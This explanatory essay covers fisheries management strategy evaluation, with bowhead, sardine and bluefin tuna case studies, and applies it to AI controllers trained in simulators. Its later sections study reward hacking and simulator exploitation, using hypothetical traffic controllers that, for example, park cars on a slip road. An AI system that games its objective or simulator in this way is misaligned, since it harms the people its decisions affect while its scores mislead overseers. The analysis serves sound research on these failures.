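Each of these models, called an operating model, simulates one version of the true stock and the fleet that fishes it. A simulated year has six steps.

1. The fish in the operating model grow, breed and die.
2. A data generator draws survey results and catch records from this "true" stock, with errors like those in real records.
3. An estimator works out the state of the stock from those data alone. It may be a full statistical model or a simple average of survey results.
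4. A harvest control rule turns the estimate into a quota.
5. An implementation model determines what the fleet takes, which may be more than the quota.
6. The operating model subtracts the catch from the true stock, and the next year begins.

The smaller stock then changes the survey results, which change the quota. Punt and colleagues regard this feedback as the main difference between MSE and simple risk assessment, in which analysts project a fixed quota forward. Simple risk assessment overstates the danger because real managers respond to new data.

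Running the real estimator inside the simulation loop can be slow. For walleye pollock in the Gulf of Alaska, 100 simulations of 45 years took more than three weeks on a fast desktop computer. Analysts often take a shortcut by adding random noise to the true stock size instead of running the estimator. When the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments on fishing, compared a full evaluation with a shortcut version, the best-performing rule was different in each. ICES later reviewed 18 evaluations and found that only four had tested the actual assessment method. The same shortcut would be risky for an AI controller, whose sensors and data processing should also be included in the test.

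### Two rules that one model cannot tell apart

Suppose a stock of $B$ tonnes grows each year by

$$rB\left(1-\frac{B}{1000}\right)$$

where $r$ is the growth rate and 1,000 tonnes is the capacity, the largest stock that the habitat can support. Growth is fastest at half of capacity. With $r = 0.4$, a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 100 tonnes a year.

Managers are considering two rules, a fixed quota of 100 tonnes and a quota of 20 per cent of the stock. If the stock starts at 500 tonnes and $r$ is 0.4, both rules take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. A fishing company that wants a predictable income might prefer the fixed quota.

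Now suppose $r$ is really 0.3. The stock can grow by at most 75 tonnes a year, so the fixed quota removes more than the stock replaces, and the shortfall widens as the stock shrinks. After 12 years only 60 tonnes remain, and in the thirteenth the fleet cannot fill its quota. Under the 20 per cent rule, the catch falls with the stock until growth and catch are equal, when the stock reaches 333 tonnes.

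The 20 per cent rule also has a weakness, which appears only if the simulated surveys can be wrong. If they overestimate the stock by 50 per cent, the rule allows a catch of 30 per cent of the real stock.

| Rule | Growth rate 0.4 | Growth rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100 tonnes | Stock 500, catch 100 | Stock exhausted in year 13 |
| 20% of the stock, with exact surveys | Stock 500, catch 100 | Stock 333, catch 67 |
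| 20% of the estimate, with surveys 50% too high | Stock 250, catch 75 | Stock dwindles slowly towards zero |

Simulating good and bad years would reveal part of the problem even at a growth rate of 0.4. If a bad year leaves the stock below 500 tonnes, the stock grows by less than 100 tonnes, and the fixed quota reduces it further. Punt and colleagues therefore say that any evaluation should at least vary the number of young fish that join the stock each year, the productivity and overall size of the stock, and the errors in the data.

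### From stated aims to statistics

Managers have to state their objectives before they compare rules. Punt and colleagues distinguish conceptual objectives, which are broad policy goals, from operational objectives, which a simulation can score. The IWC's conceptual objectives for aboriginal whaling are that hunting should not seriously raise the risk of extinction, that native people should be able to hunt as much as their culture and nutrition require, and that whale populations should reach and stay at healthy levels. For some populations, meeting the hunters' needs may conflict with the other two goals.

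Scientists might turn a goal such as "avoid overfishing" into an operational objective by requiring that the annual probability of the stock falling below 20 per cent of its unfished level stay at or below 5 per cent. Even a numerical risk limit can be ambiguous. ICES lists three ways to compute the risk of falling below a threshold: the average over all years, the highest risk in any one year, and the chance of it happening at least once during the simulation. If the risk is 5 per cent in each of 20 years, and the years are independent, the average and highest annual risks are both 5 per cent, but the chance of falling below the threshold at least once is 64 per cent. Managers who think they have limited the risk over the whole period to 5 per cent may therefore have approved a rule under which the stock will probably fall below the threshold.

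The recommended setting for this work is a workshop where managers, fishers and other stakeholders can criticise a draft. The statistics also have to make sense to them. Many stakeholders struggle with a coefficient of variation but easily understand the share of years in which the catch falls below a useful level. For Pacific sardine, the final list of statistics included how often the fishery would close or catch less than 50,000 tonnes, and how often the stock would fall below 400,000 tonnes, a rough indicator of whether predators would have enough to eat.

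Reinforcement learning normally combines such aims into one reward. Fisheries managers have generally refused to combine them, because they want to see how each rule performs on each objective. Punt and colleagues know of no rule in use that managers chose by maximising a single combined score. Analysts instead plot the results for each objective side by side, often after discarding any rule that fails a minimum standard. A high average catch often conflicts with a steady one. If a rule can't cut the quota quickly when the stock is low, it has to keep the quota lower in ordinary years.

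Seeing these results can change what people ask for. In South Africa, managers ran simulated fisheries themselves, setting each year's catch from the data they would have had in practice, and this helped them understand the conflict between catch and stability. South African boats that fish for anchovy also catch young sardine by accident, so a larger anchovy quota means a smaller quota of adult sardine, which is worth more. For a time, each company chose its own balance between the two species, so the companies didn't have to agree on one objective. Scientists calculated the quotas that would follow from each choice, gave each company its share of those quotas, and added up the shares to get the national totals.

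### Likely models and harsher ones

Evaluators divide the operating models into two groups. The reference set covers the most plausible hypotheses, and managers choose a rule mainly by its results there. The robustness set covers less likely but plausible conditions, such as a sudden die-off or a lasting change in the climate. Evaluators use it to test whether a rule still behaves as intended, and they can also use it to distinguish between rules that perform about equally well in the reference set. In the invented fishery above, the two growth rates would belong in the reference set, and a year in which half the fish die would belong in the robustness set.

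In *An updated roadmap for MSE development*, Carruthers (2024) compares operating models to the simulated flight conditions used to train and assess pilots. Operating models are stress tests, so one can be useful even if nobody expects it to come true, as long as a rule that fails in it would be a bad rule to adopt. Each operating model usually represents a hypothesis that somebody has proposed and can defend, whereas the randomised simulators used in machine learning typically draw their settings from a range.

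Punt and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty:

- natural variation from year to year
- unknown values, such as the growth rate in the example
- the structure of the model, such as whether an area holds one stock or two
- errors in the data and in the assessments that use them
- the difference between the quota and what people do with it, including illegal catches and managers who ignore the rule's advice

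In some fisheries, the last of these has mattered more than all the others.

The scientists also have to decide how much each model should count. For commercial whaling, the IWC's scientific committee ranks the plausibility of every assumption as high, medium or low. A trial takes the rank of its least plausible assumption, and the committee ignores trials ranked low. If the members can't agree on an assumption, they rank it medium, so disagreement alone doesn't remove a trial.

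### Whales and sardines

Bowhead whales in the Bering, Chukchi and Beaufort Seas can live for more than a century, and aboriginal hunters in Alaska and Russia still take small numbers. The IWC limits how many whales the hunters may strike, because some struck whales die without being landed. Work on a rule for setting this limit began in 1995. The hunters and their scientific representatives supplied a "need envelope", the range of strikes they might need in each of the next 100 years. Several teams then competed to design a rule that would meet those needs while protecting the whales, and in 2003 the IWC adopted the average of the two best rules.

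The trials covered errors in counting whales, gradual changes in carrying capacity and occasional catastrophes. One assumed that people would time the surveys to obtain the highest possible strike limit. Later evidence suggested that the population might be two stocks, which the original trials had not considered. The IWC reviewed the rule in 2007 with new models that included two stocks. The rule performed about as well as before, so the IWC kept it.

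The Pacific sardine rule, which set the United States catch from 1998 to 2012, did not survive new evidence in the same way. The rule was

$$\text{catch} = (\text{stock} - 150{,}000) \times f \times 0.87$$

up to a maximum of 200,000 tonnes. The stock is the estimated weight of sardines at least a year old, and 0.87 is the share of them in US waters. Fishing stops when the stock falls below 150,000 tonnes. The fraction $f$ ranged from 5 to 15 per cent, depending on a three-year average of the water temperature at Scripps Pier in La Jolla, California, because sardines had reproduced better in some temperatures than in others. For a stock of one million tonnes, that temperature alone could move the catch from about 37,000 tonnes to about 111,000.

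The simulations behind the 1998 rule had linked the stock's productivity to an environmental variable, and that link held only while the temperature at the pier reflected temperatures offshore. In 2013, a workshop found that the pier temperature no longer followed the same trend as most offshore measurements. Sardine reproduction was more closely related to temperatures from an offshore survey, so scientists built new operating models, and managers revised the rule in 2014.

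Punt and colleagues judge that the whale evaluation followed best practice as far as possible, while the sardine evaluation of 2013 and 2014 used several shortcuts because of a deadline. It added noise to the true stock size instead of running the real assessment. It also left out the fish that the US fleet sometimes catches from a separate southern population.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages two stocks of bluefin, one that spawns mainly in the Mediterranean and a western one that spawns in the Gulf of Mexico and possibly elsewhere. The stocks mix in the Atlantic, so a boat on one side may catch fish from the other side's stock. When it adopted a single procedure for both stocks, ICCAT (2022) set four objectives.

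| Aim | Requirement | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Status | At least a 60% chance that each stock is neither overfished nor being fished too hard | Condition of the stock in 2052 |
| Safety | At most a 15% chance that either stock falls below the danger level | Lowest point reached in years 11 to 30 |
| Yield | The highest possible catch | Median quota over 10 and 30 years |
| Stability | No rise above 20% or cut above 35% between three-year periods | Change in quota between periods |

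The danger level is 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. These numbers were negotiated. An ICCAT draft had required a chance of more than 65 per cent of meeting the status measure. The safety measure leaves out the first ten years because some models start with a depleted stock, which needs time to recover. A rule could therefore let a stock fall below the danger level before 2033 without failing that measure.

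ICCAT's scientists scored each candidate rule on 48 operating models, with 48 simulations of each, which makes 2,304 runs of 30 years. The winning rule has no model of the fish population inside it. It averages five indices of abundance for each side of the ocean, from sources such as surveys of larvae and the catch rates of Japanese longline boats. Call the three-year average of the combined index $J$. For the western side, the rule first calculates

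$$Q = \begin{cases} 2269\,\beta\, J/J_{2017} & \text{if } J \ge 1 \\ 2269\,\beta\, J^2/J_{2017} & \text{if } J < 1 \end{cases}$$

where 2,269 tonnes is the catch in 2020, $J_{2017}$ is the index in 2017, and $\beta$ sets how hard the fleet may fish. If the index falls from 1 to 0.5, $Q$ falls to a quarter of its value, so the fleet takes a smaller share of a smaller stock.

The rule then limits the change by dividing $Q$ by the previous quota and taking the square root, which turns a 21 per cent rise into a 10 per cent rise. It also applies the limits on rises and cuts, and leaves the western quota unchanged if the change would be under 50 tonnes. Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022), who developed the rule, found in *BR CMP as at end August 2022* that an adjustment to reduce variation lowered the typical change in quota by about 25 per cent, with almost no loss on the other statistics. Without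 the simulations, managers might have assumed that steadier quotas would mean giving up more catch or safety.

The designers tuned the rule's parameters until the simulations met the managers' specifications. In one case, they tripled the weight of three western indices to avoid a steep drop in the median quota in the 2030s. The 60 per cent result partly reflects this tuning, so it is weaker evidence than a result on models they hadn't used. However, the rule has few parameters, and anyone can read the formula and see why a quota rose or fell. A large neural network can fit the peculiarities of its simulators far more closely, and its behaviour is much harder to inspect.

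### When reality leaves the simulated range

Many procedures let managers suspend or change the rule in "exceptional circumstances", usually when new data fall outside the range that the simulations projected. Punt and colleagues consider such provisions part of best practice, but when they wrote, most procedures lacked them, including those for bowheads and sardines.

The check works because every simulation also produces simulated survey data, so before managers adopt the rule, scientists know what future surveys should look like if at least one of their models is roughly right. Suppose the models of a stock project an abundance index between 0.6 and 1.8 five years from now. A real index of 0.3 would mean that all of them are wrong in some important way, and the rule's good results in those models would no longer be a reason to follow it.

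ICCAT's scientists make this check every year for bluefin. In April 2025 they discussed a genetic estimate of the size of the western stock (ICCAT, 2025). Researchers had compared about 9,000 adult fish with about 4,000 larvae and found 56 parent-offspring pairs. In a larger population, a sampled adult is less likely to be the parent of a sampled larva, so the number of matches indicates how many adults there are. The method gave an estimate of about 21,000 tonnes of spawning fish in 2018, which was within the range of the 48 models' estimates but higher than most of them. Population size was the uncertainty that affected the results most.

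An estimate inside the range is not obviously exceptional, but it suggests many of the models are too pessimistic. The scientists ordered a partial refit of the models, and by the end of the year they still had not agreed whether exceptional circumstances existed. Under the protocol, the rule's quota of 2,568 tonnes for the western side should then have applied. Instead, ICCAT (2025) set a quota of 3,081.6 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028.

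The commission set the quota at exactly 120 per cent of the rule's figure, the highest total catch that the protocol treats as normal. The European Union commented that ICCAT had "stretched the scientific advice to the maximum". The larger quota may do no harm, given the genetic estimate, and one of the robustness models already included catches 20 per cent above the quota. But it leaves no margin, so any catch above the new quota will count as an exceptional circumstance.

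The larger quota may also affect the next one, because the rule calculates each quota from the previous one. If the scientists enter 3,081.6 tonnes in 2028 instead of 2,568, the square root in the rule will make the next western quota about 10 per cent higher, unless a limit on changes applies. ICCAT has promised to follow the procedure strictly for 2029 to 2031, after a review that may revise it. The new eastern quota is 48,403 tonnes, a rise of nearly 20 per cent according to the industry body Europêche, which is close to the most the rule allows in one step.

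Data can also fail without any sudden change in the stock. In 2023, Portugal's tuna traps filled their quota much earlier and faster than ever before. The statistical method behind one of the eastern indices could not handle the change, so ICCAT's scientists left that year out. The bluefin rule allows for such gaps by dropping a missing index from that year's average. The IWC's procedure for commercial whaling is stricter and cuts catch limits to zero if no new survey arrives within a set period. This gives whaling countries a reason to keep counting whales and prevents quotas from staying high when information is lacking.

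### Cost, weights and shared blind spots

MSE takes a lot of work. Carruthers notes that regional fisheries in British Columbia can adopt a procedure within months, while the one for Atlantic bluefin took many scientists several years. ICCAT had eight evaluations in progress and expected to work on five or six of them in 2025 and 2026, which raised concern about its scientists' capacity. A procedure partly makes up for this by saving work later. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* explains that stock assessments no longer have to produce a recommended bluefin quota each year and can concentrate on the condition of the stock. Punt and colleagues concede that a poorly conducted MSE is likely to be less useful than a traditional assessment with ad hoc advice.

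Governments keep adopting these procedures despite the cost. ICCAT had adopted them for northern albacore, bluefin and northern swordfish by December 2024 (ICCAT, 2024), and it added western skipjack in November 2025, according to The Log. In September 2026, the commission that manages tuna in the eastern Pacific agreed on a harvest strategy for Pacific bluefin after ten years of research and mediation. De Augustinis (2026) reports in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to new harvest strategy* that the stock had fallen to 2.6 per cent of its historic level about a decade ago and has since recovered substantially. The strategy allows slightly larger catches now and cuts them automatically if the stock declines again. The same meeting failed to agree on a plan for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack.

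Another objection concerns the weighting of models. A rule's reported 60 per cent chance of success is the share of simulated runs that succeeded, which depends on the models scientists included and how much weight they gave each one. Managers may mistake it for a fact about the ocean. At the meeting in April 2025, analysts gave more weight to the bluefin models that agreed with the genetic estimate, and this alone changed the rule's results for the western stock. They warned against relying on the new numbers until the models were refitted.

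Punt and colleagues reply that MSE is better at comparing rules than at predicting exact outcomes. Medians across a balanced set of models should be fairly reliable, while very high and very low percentiles depend more on which models are in the set. They advise against standards such as a 0.1 per cent annual chance of overfishing, because simulations estimate such small probabilities badly. This defence works well for choosing between two rules, but less well for judging whether the best available rule is safe enough, which a city would have to do before letting an AI controller run its roads.

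The hardest problem is that all the models may leave out the same thing. Punt and colleagues report a complaint by Kraak and colleagues that the choice of uncertainties is often arbitrary, and that some European evaluations ignored where the fish live. They reply that the scientists were wrong to leave out location if it mattered in those fisheries, and they provide a standard list of factors to consider. A list compiled from past surprises helps with errors that others have already made. Scientists working on southern bluefin tuna at first overlooked the possibility that past catches were far larger than recorded. Every model that relied on those records shared the error, so adding more models of the same kind would not have revealed it.

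Punt and colleagues accept that nobody can identify every important uncertainty in advance. They conclude that a procedure should not run automatically for many years, and recommend regular reviews in addition to the exceptional circumstances provisions. The IWC usually reviews its procedures every five years, and ICCAT will review the bluefin procedure by 2028 and every six years after that.

These safeguards detect a missing factor only if it affects something that people measure. ICCAT (2025) acknowledges that its evaluation for tropical tunas cannot address the accidental catch of other species or effects on the wider ecosystem. If a rule for those tunas led boats to kill many more turtles, the tuna data could still stay within the simulated range every year, and the annual check would find nothing exceptional.

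## Why optimising inside an imperfect simulator misleads

Fisheries managers usually choose from a short list of harvest rules, whereas training an AI controller can mean searching through thousands or millions of candidates and keeping the one with the highest simulated score. That score tends to be too high even if the simulator is right on average, because the search favours candidates whose scores the simulator overestimates. Systematic faults in the simulator make this problem worse, since the search can lead a controller into the conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

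### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a city tests ten equally good traffic controllers in a simulator, and each score is off by a random amount because the city ran each controller only a few times. The controller with the highest score probably got lucky, so it will do worse on the road than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because it comes from picking the highest estimate.

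They calculated the size of this overestimate for independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three equally good options seems 0.85 better than it is, and the best-looking of ten seems about 1.5 better. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000. If the errors have a standard deviation of two minutes of journey time, the best-looking of 1,000 equally good controllers will seem to save about six and a half minutes more than it really does.

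The overstatement grows slowly after that. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations for $n$ candidates, which is only 5.3 for a million. But this slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed, so that huge ones almost never occur. If a simulator has a rare bug that awards an enormous score, a longer search is more likely to find it.

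Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $c$ be the chosen controller and $b$ the one that is truly best, with true scores $v$ and estimates $\hat v$. The estimate for $c$ is at least as high as the estimate for $b$, and the true score of $c$ is no higher than that of $b$, so

$$\hat v_c - v_c \ge \hat v_b - v_b$$

The right-hand side averages zero, because $b$ is the best controller whatever the estimates are. The disappointment on the left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

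The overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good. If three controllers have true scores one standard deviation apart, the winner's score is overstated by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the winner is the best controller 73 per cent of the time. If the scores are two standard deviations apart, the overstatement falls to 0.21 and the winner is the best controller 92 per cent of the time. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper gave overstatements of 0.22 and 0.05.

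Shared errors also reduce the curse. Suppose two controllers are equally good and each estimate has an even chance of being one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the higher estimate is half a point too high on average. If both errors always go the same way, the average overstatement is zero. A simulator in which everybody drives slightly too fast may therefore barely affect a comparison between controllers, although it makes all of them look better than they are.

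Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, and moving noisy estimates further. For example, if the real differences between controllers are about as large as the errors, each score should move halfway to the average. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is a fair question about a new kind of controller with no track record. An easier remedy is to run the winner again with fresh random inputs. This removes the effect of luck in a small number of runs, but any error in the simulator will recur in every run.

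The curse can also arise when designers revise the objective. If they try ten written objectives and keep the one whose controller produces the shortest simulated journeys, that journey time is probably an underestimate, because they selected on it. They need new runs to check it.

### Errors that more data do not remove

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that the predicted gain from a policy chosen using a fitted model can be entirely false. This can happen even when the model is accurate and stable, the historical decisions were random, and the analysts used one part of the data to choose the policy and another to evaluate it. Analysts often cite accuracy or data splitting to defend such results, but even together these don't establish that the gain is real.

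Their simplest example has a single decision, a number between 0 and 1, which could be the share of waiting cars that a ramp meter lets onto the motorway. Suppose traffic flow rises in proportion to this share, reaches 100 at a share of 0.99, and then falls steeply to zero at 1. Analysts fit a straight line that starts at zero to unlimited records from meters set at random. The line predicts a flow of 99.5 at a share of 1, where the true flow is zero. An optimiser picks that setting because the line is highest there.

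By the usual standards this is a good model, with a root-mean-square error across all the settings of less than 6 points on a scale of 100. Splitting the data doesn't help, because with unlimited records every sample produces the same line. The optimiser goes wrong because a straight line can't fit the one bend in the flow, which is where the optimiser ends up.

A more flexible model could fit a curve, but analysts have to constrain such models to stop them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues construct a second example in which this constraint biases the predictions and again produces a false gain. In general, when analysts choose a policy using one dataset and score it using another, the expected score from the model equals the policy's true score plus the model's average error on the decisions that the policy makes. The model's error on past decisions may be a poor estimate of that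 average.

To see how much this matters in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Their synthetic data closely resembled the real data, except that no assignment rule could do better than chance. The standard method still produced an estimated employment gain of around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent reported in published studies of real programmes. This doesn't prove the published gains false, and after Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those studies established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model.

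Such methods use only the recorded cases where the old management happened to do what the new policy would have done. They work when past decisions were partly random, with known probabilities, which is seldom true of a fishery or a power grid. That may be why models are so popular. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from one management journal in which researchers had fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. The researchers evaluated the decision with a model in 53 of the papers, and in 35 they used the same model they had optimised against.

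### How one-step errors build up

Many of these studies concern a single decision per person. But a traffic or epidemic controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation the next one starts from, so a small error early in a run can change everything after it. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the resulting error.

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. These weights add up to

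$$h = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, $h$ is also the highest possible score. The horizon is not a sharp cut-off. With an effective horizon of 10, the steps after the tenth still carry about 35 per cent of the total weight.

The one-step error $\delta$ is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event in the next step, over all situations and actions. If the simulated chance of a jam in the next minute is 1 per cent and the real chance is 2 per cent, $\delta$ is at least 0.01.

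If the simulator calculates rewards correctly, the original lemma limits the difference between the simulated and real scores of any controller to

$$h(h-1)\,\delta$$

The horizon appears twice because there are about $h$ steps at which the simulated run can go wrong, and each mistake can affect about $h$ steps of reward. Errors in the rewards are less serious because the limit on their effect grows with $h$ rather than $h^2$.

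This formula can give absurd results. With a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.05, it allows a difference of 495 points between two scores that cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the standard proof counts the same lost probability more than once. After $t$ steps, the simulated and real systems must still agree on at least a share $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability. Using this fact, they reduced the limit to

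$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

which is 83 points in the same case.

Nobody can reduce this bound further, because Lobel and Parr constructed two systems that differ by exactly this amount. In a traffic version of their example, a road earns one point a minute until it jams, and a jam is permanent. The real road has a 1 per cent chance of jamming in any minute, and the simulated one never jams. With a horizon of 100, the simulator predicts a score of 100, but the real score is about 50 because the road earns nothing after a jam.

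If a simulator's estimate of any controller's performance is off by at most $B$, the controller chosen by training in the simulator can perform up to $2B$ worse in the real system than the best controller. This is because the simulator may underestimate the best controller's performance by $B$ and overestimate the chosen controller's by the same amount.

Some versions of the lemma replace the worst-case error with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over the situations that the controller visits in the simulator, so errors in situations it never reaches don't affect the limit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines the average error on the recorded data with a measure of how much the new controller differs from the one that produced the data. Both versions are more useful than the worst-case one, but the limit still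 grows with the square of the horizon. They also imply that a simulator is most reliable for controllers that behave much like the one that produced the data, whereas tests of an objective are often meant to find strange behaviour that nobody has tried, such as parking cars on a slip road.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from training the simulator differently, because better proofs cannot remove the dependence on the horizon.

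### When the simulator prefers the wrong controller

A simulator can get every score wrong and still identify the best controller. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) notes that the ranking of two controllers depends only on the difference between the simulator's errors on them. Suppose their true scores are 60 and 55. If the simulator scores both 20 too low, it reports 40 and 35 and gets the order right. If it scores the first correctly and the second 6 too high, it reports 60 and 61 and gets the order wrong, even though its errors are much smaller.

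*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its formal definition of simulator exploitation on such reversals. Let $T$ be the real system, $\hat T$ the simulator, and $J$ the total written reward that a controller can expect in each. The pair is exploitable if there are two controllers $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

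so that $\pi$ is better in reality and $\pi'$ is better in the simulator. The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. They keep the system the same and compare two rewards, one of which favours $\pi$ and the other $\pi'$. A wrong simulator and a wrong objective can thus cause the same kind of mistake, in which optimisation moves towards a controller that is really worse.

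The paper's main theorem shows that this is practically unavoidable. The theorem excludes pairs in which the real system or the simulator is trivial, meaning that every controller gets the same score in it, and pairs in which the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all controllers identically. Every other pair is exploitable if the set of available controllers contains an open set. An open set here is a region in which one can slightly adjust the probability of any action in any situation, in any combination, without leaving the region.

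For example, suppose a controller has two settings, A and B. In the simulator, raising either setting by one unit adds a point to the score. On the real road, raising B by one unit adds a point and raising A does nothing. Raising A by two units and lowering B by one therefore increases the simulated score by one point but reduces the real score by one, so the controllers before and after the change are an exploiting pair. Such a change exists wherever the direction of steepest improvement (the gradient) differs between the simulator and reality.

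A region has no reversals only if the two directions agree everywhere in it. The paper proves that the simulator then ranks every controller correctly, including those outside the region. This is because the score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in one small region determine it everywhere. An imperfect simulator therefore has reversals in every region, however small, so restricting the search to controllers that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't avoid them.

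A short list of fixed candidates contains no open set, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list, apart from some special cases, allows a proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for simulators, but every possible simulator correctly ranks the three controllers in its counterexample. One earns the reward at every step, one sometimes earns it, and one never does. A wrong simulator may or may not change the ranking of a list of harvest rules, so the analysts have to check each case.

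### Telling a bad simulator from a bad objective

The same paper proves that any exploitation of a simulator could also have come from a reward hack. If the simulator wrongly ranks a controller $\pi'$ above $\pi$, one can define a new reward that scores each combination of situation and action by how much more often $\pi'$ produces it in the real system than $\pi$ does. Under this reward, even a perfect simulator would rank $\pi'$ above $\pi$.

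An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the controller's behaviour alone whether the objective or the simulator is at fault. Suppose a simulated run ends with automated cars parked on the slip road. The city may have rewarded average speed in an accurate simulator, in which case it should change the objective. Or it may have rewarded short journeys in a simulator that starts each car's clock only when the car joins the motorway, in which case it should change the simulator.

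Measuring the written objective in the real system shows whether the objective or the simulator was wrong. If average speed rises on the road but drivers complain about delays, the simulator was right and the objective was wrong. If the city's objective was "short journeys" and real journeys are much longer than the simulated ones, the simulator was wrong. Without real data, a team can only trace how the simulator calculated the score, for example by checking when it starts timing each journey.

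Not every error in a reward can be reproduced by an error in the simulator. Suppose a city wants its controller to warn drivers only rarely, but the written reward increases with each warning. Even a perfect traffic model would not correct this error, because the city's goal and the written reward both depend only on what the controller does, not on how traffic responds. For the same reason, no fault in the traffic model could make the city's goal favour frequent warnings.

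These results are a reason to find the cause of a fault before changing the objective. If the simulator's clock starts too late, a penalty for parked cars will remove the symptom without correcting the clock. The next controller may hold cars in a side street, where waiting is still not penalised.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals often don't matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. The simulator counts as exploitable at that tolerance only if one controller scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher in the real system and the other scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher in the simulator. With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 equals the maximum reward for one step.

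Lobel and Parr's limit then gives a guarantee. No reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and a one-step error of 0.01, the term under the root is 400, so $H = (2+20)/2 = 11$ steps. At this tolerance the formula simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so extending the horizon about tenfold, to 100 steps, requires reducing the error about a hundredfold, to about 0.0001.

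That requirement is steep partly because the tolerance stays fixed at one point while the maximum score grows with the horizon. One point is 9 per cent of the maximum at a horizon of 11 but 1 per cent at 100. If the evaluators instead accept reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum score, the safe horizon becomes about $1+0.11/\delta$.

| One-step error | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the maximum |
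|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 112 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1,112 steps |

The applicable column depends on the harm. A fixed tolerance suits a controller that might overwhelm a hospital, since a week with an overwhelmed hospital is no more acceptable in a long run than in a short one. A percentage makes more sense for average commuting time.

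The definition of tolerance has a gap, because it counts two controllers as an exploitable pair only if the difference between them is large both in the simulator and in reality. If two controllers score almost the same in the simulator but one is disastrous in reality, the pair doesn't count. The safe-horizon condition is stronger. It keeps the simulator's error on every score within the tolerance, so a controller that is best in the simulator can fall short of the real optimum by at most twice the tolerance.

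Lowering the discount factor until the horizon is safe for a poor simulator can create a specification failure, because the discount factor is part of the written objective. The paper notes that shortening the horizon agrees with a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues, who found that planners should look less far ahead when data are scarce. In the invented fishery with a growth rate of 0.4, however, a tonne of fish left in the sea becomes at most 1.4 tonnes a year later. With an effective horizon of two years, the discount factor is 0.5, so those 1.4 tonnes are worth only 0.7 today. A controller that maximises the discounted catch would therefore take every fish in the first year, even in a perfect simulator.

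### From the theorems to a real digital twin

The inevitability theorem guarantees that a reversal exists, but it doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether training will find it. The paper gives examples with an effective horizon of 10, where the highest possible score is also 10. One simulator had a one-step error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while another had an error of 0.64 and a reversal of 4.35. A third, with an error of 0.14, ranked all the controllers in the comparison correctly, although the guarantee could only rule out reversals above 5.58. The size of the one-step error is thus a poor guide to the damage, which depends on where the errors are and whether controllers that look better in the simulator steer the system there.

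The theorems also assume a finite number of situations, and their measure of error suits continuous quantities badly because it compares probabilities and ignores how close two outcomes are. If a simulator predicts that a car will travel at exactly 20.0 metres per second and the car travels at 20.1, the one-step error is 1, the highest possible. The safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is then two steps, even though an engineer would call the prediction excellent. Dividing speeds into broad bands helps, but the result then depends on how the bands are chosen.

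The theorem may not apply to neural networks. A network with fewer adjustable numbers than the system has situations cannot vary its action in each situation independently, so the controllers it can represent contain no open set, which the theorem requires. This is little reassurance, because the theorem then guarantees nothing either way. The mathematics also assumes that the real system is fixed, but drivers and fishers may change their habits once a new controller takes over, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

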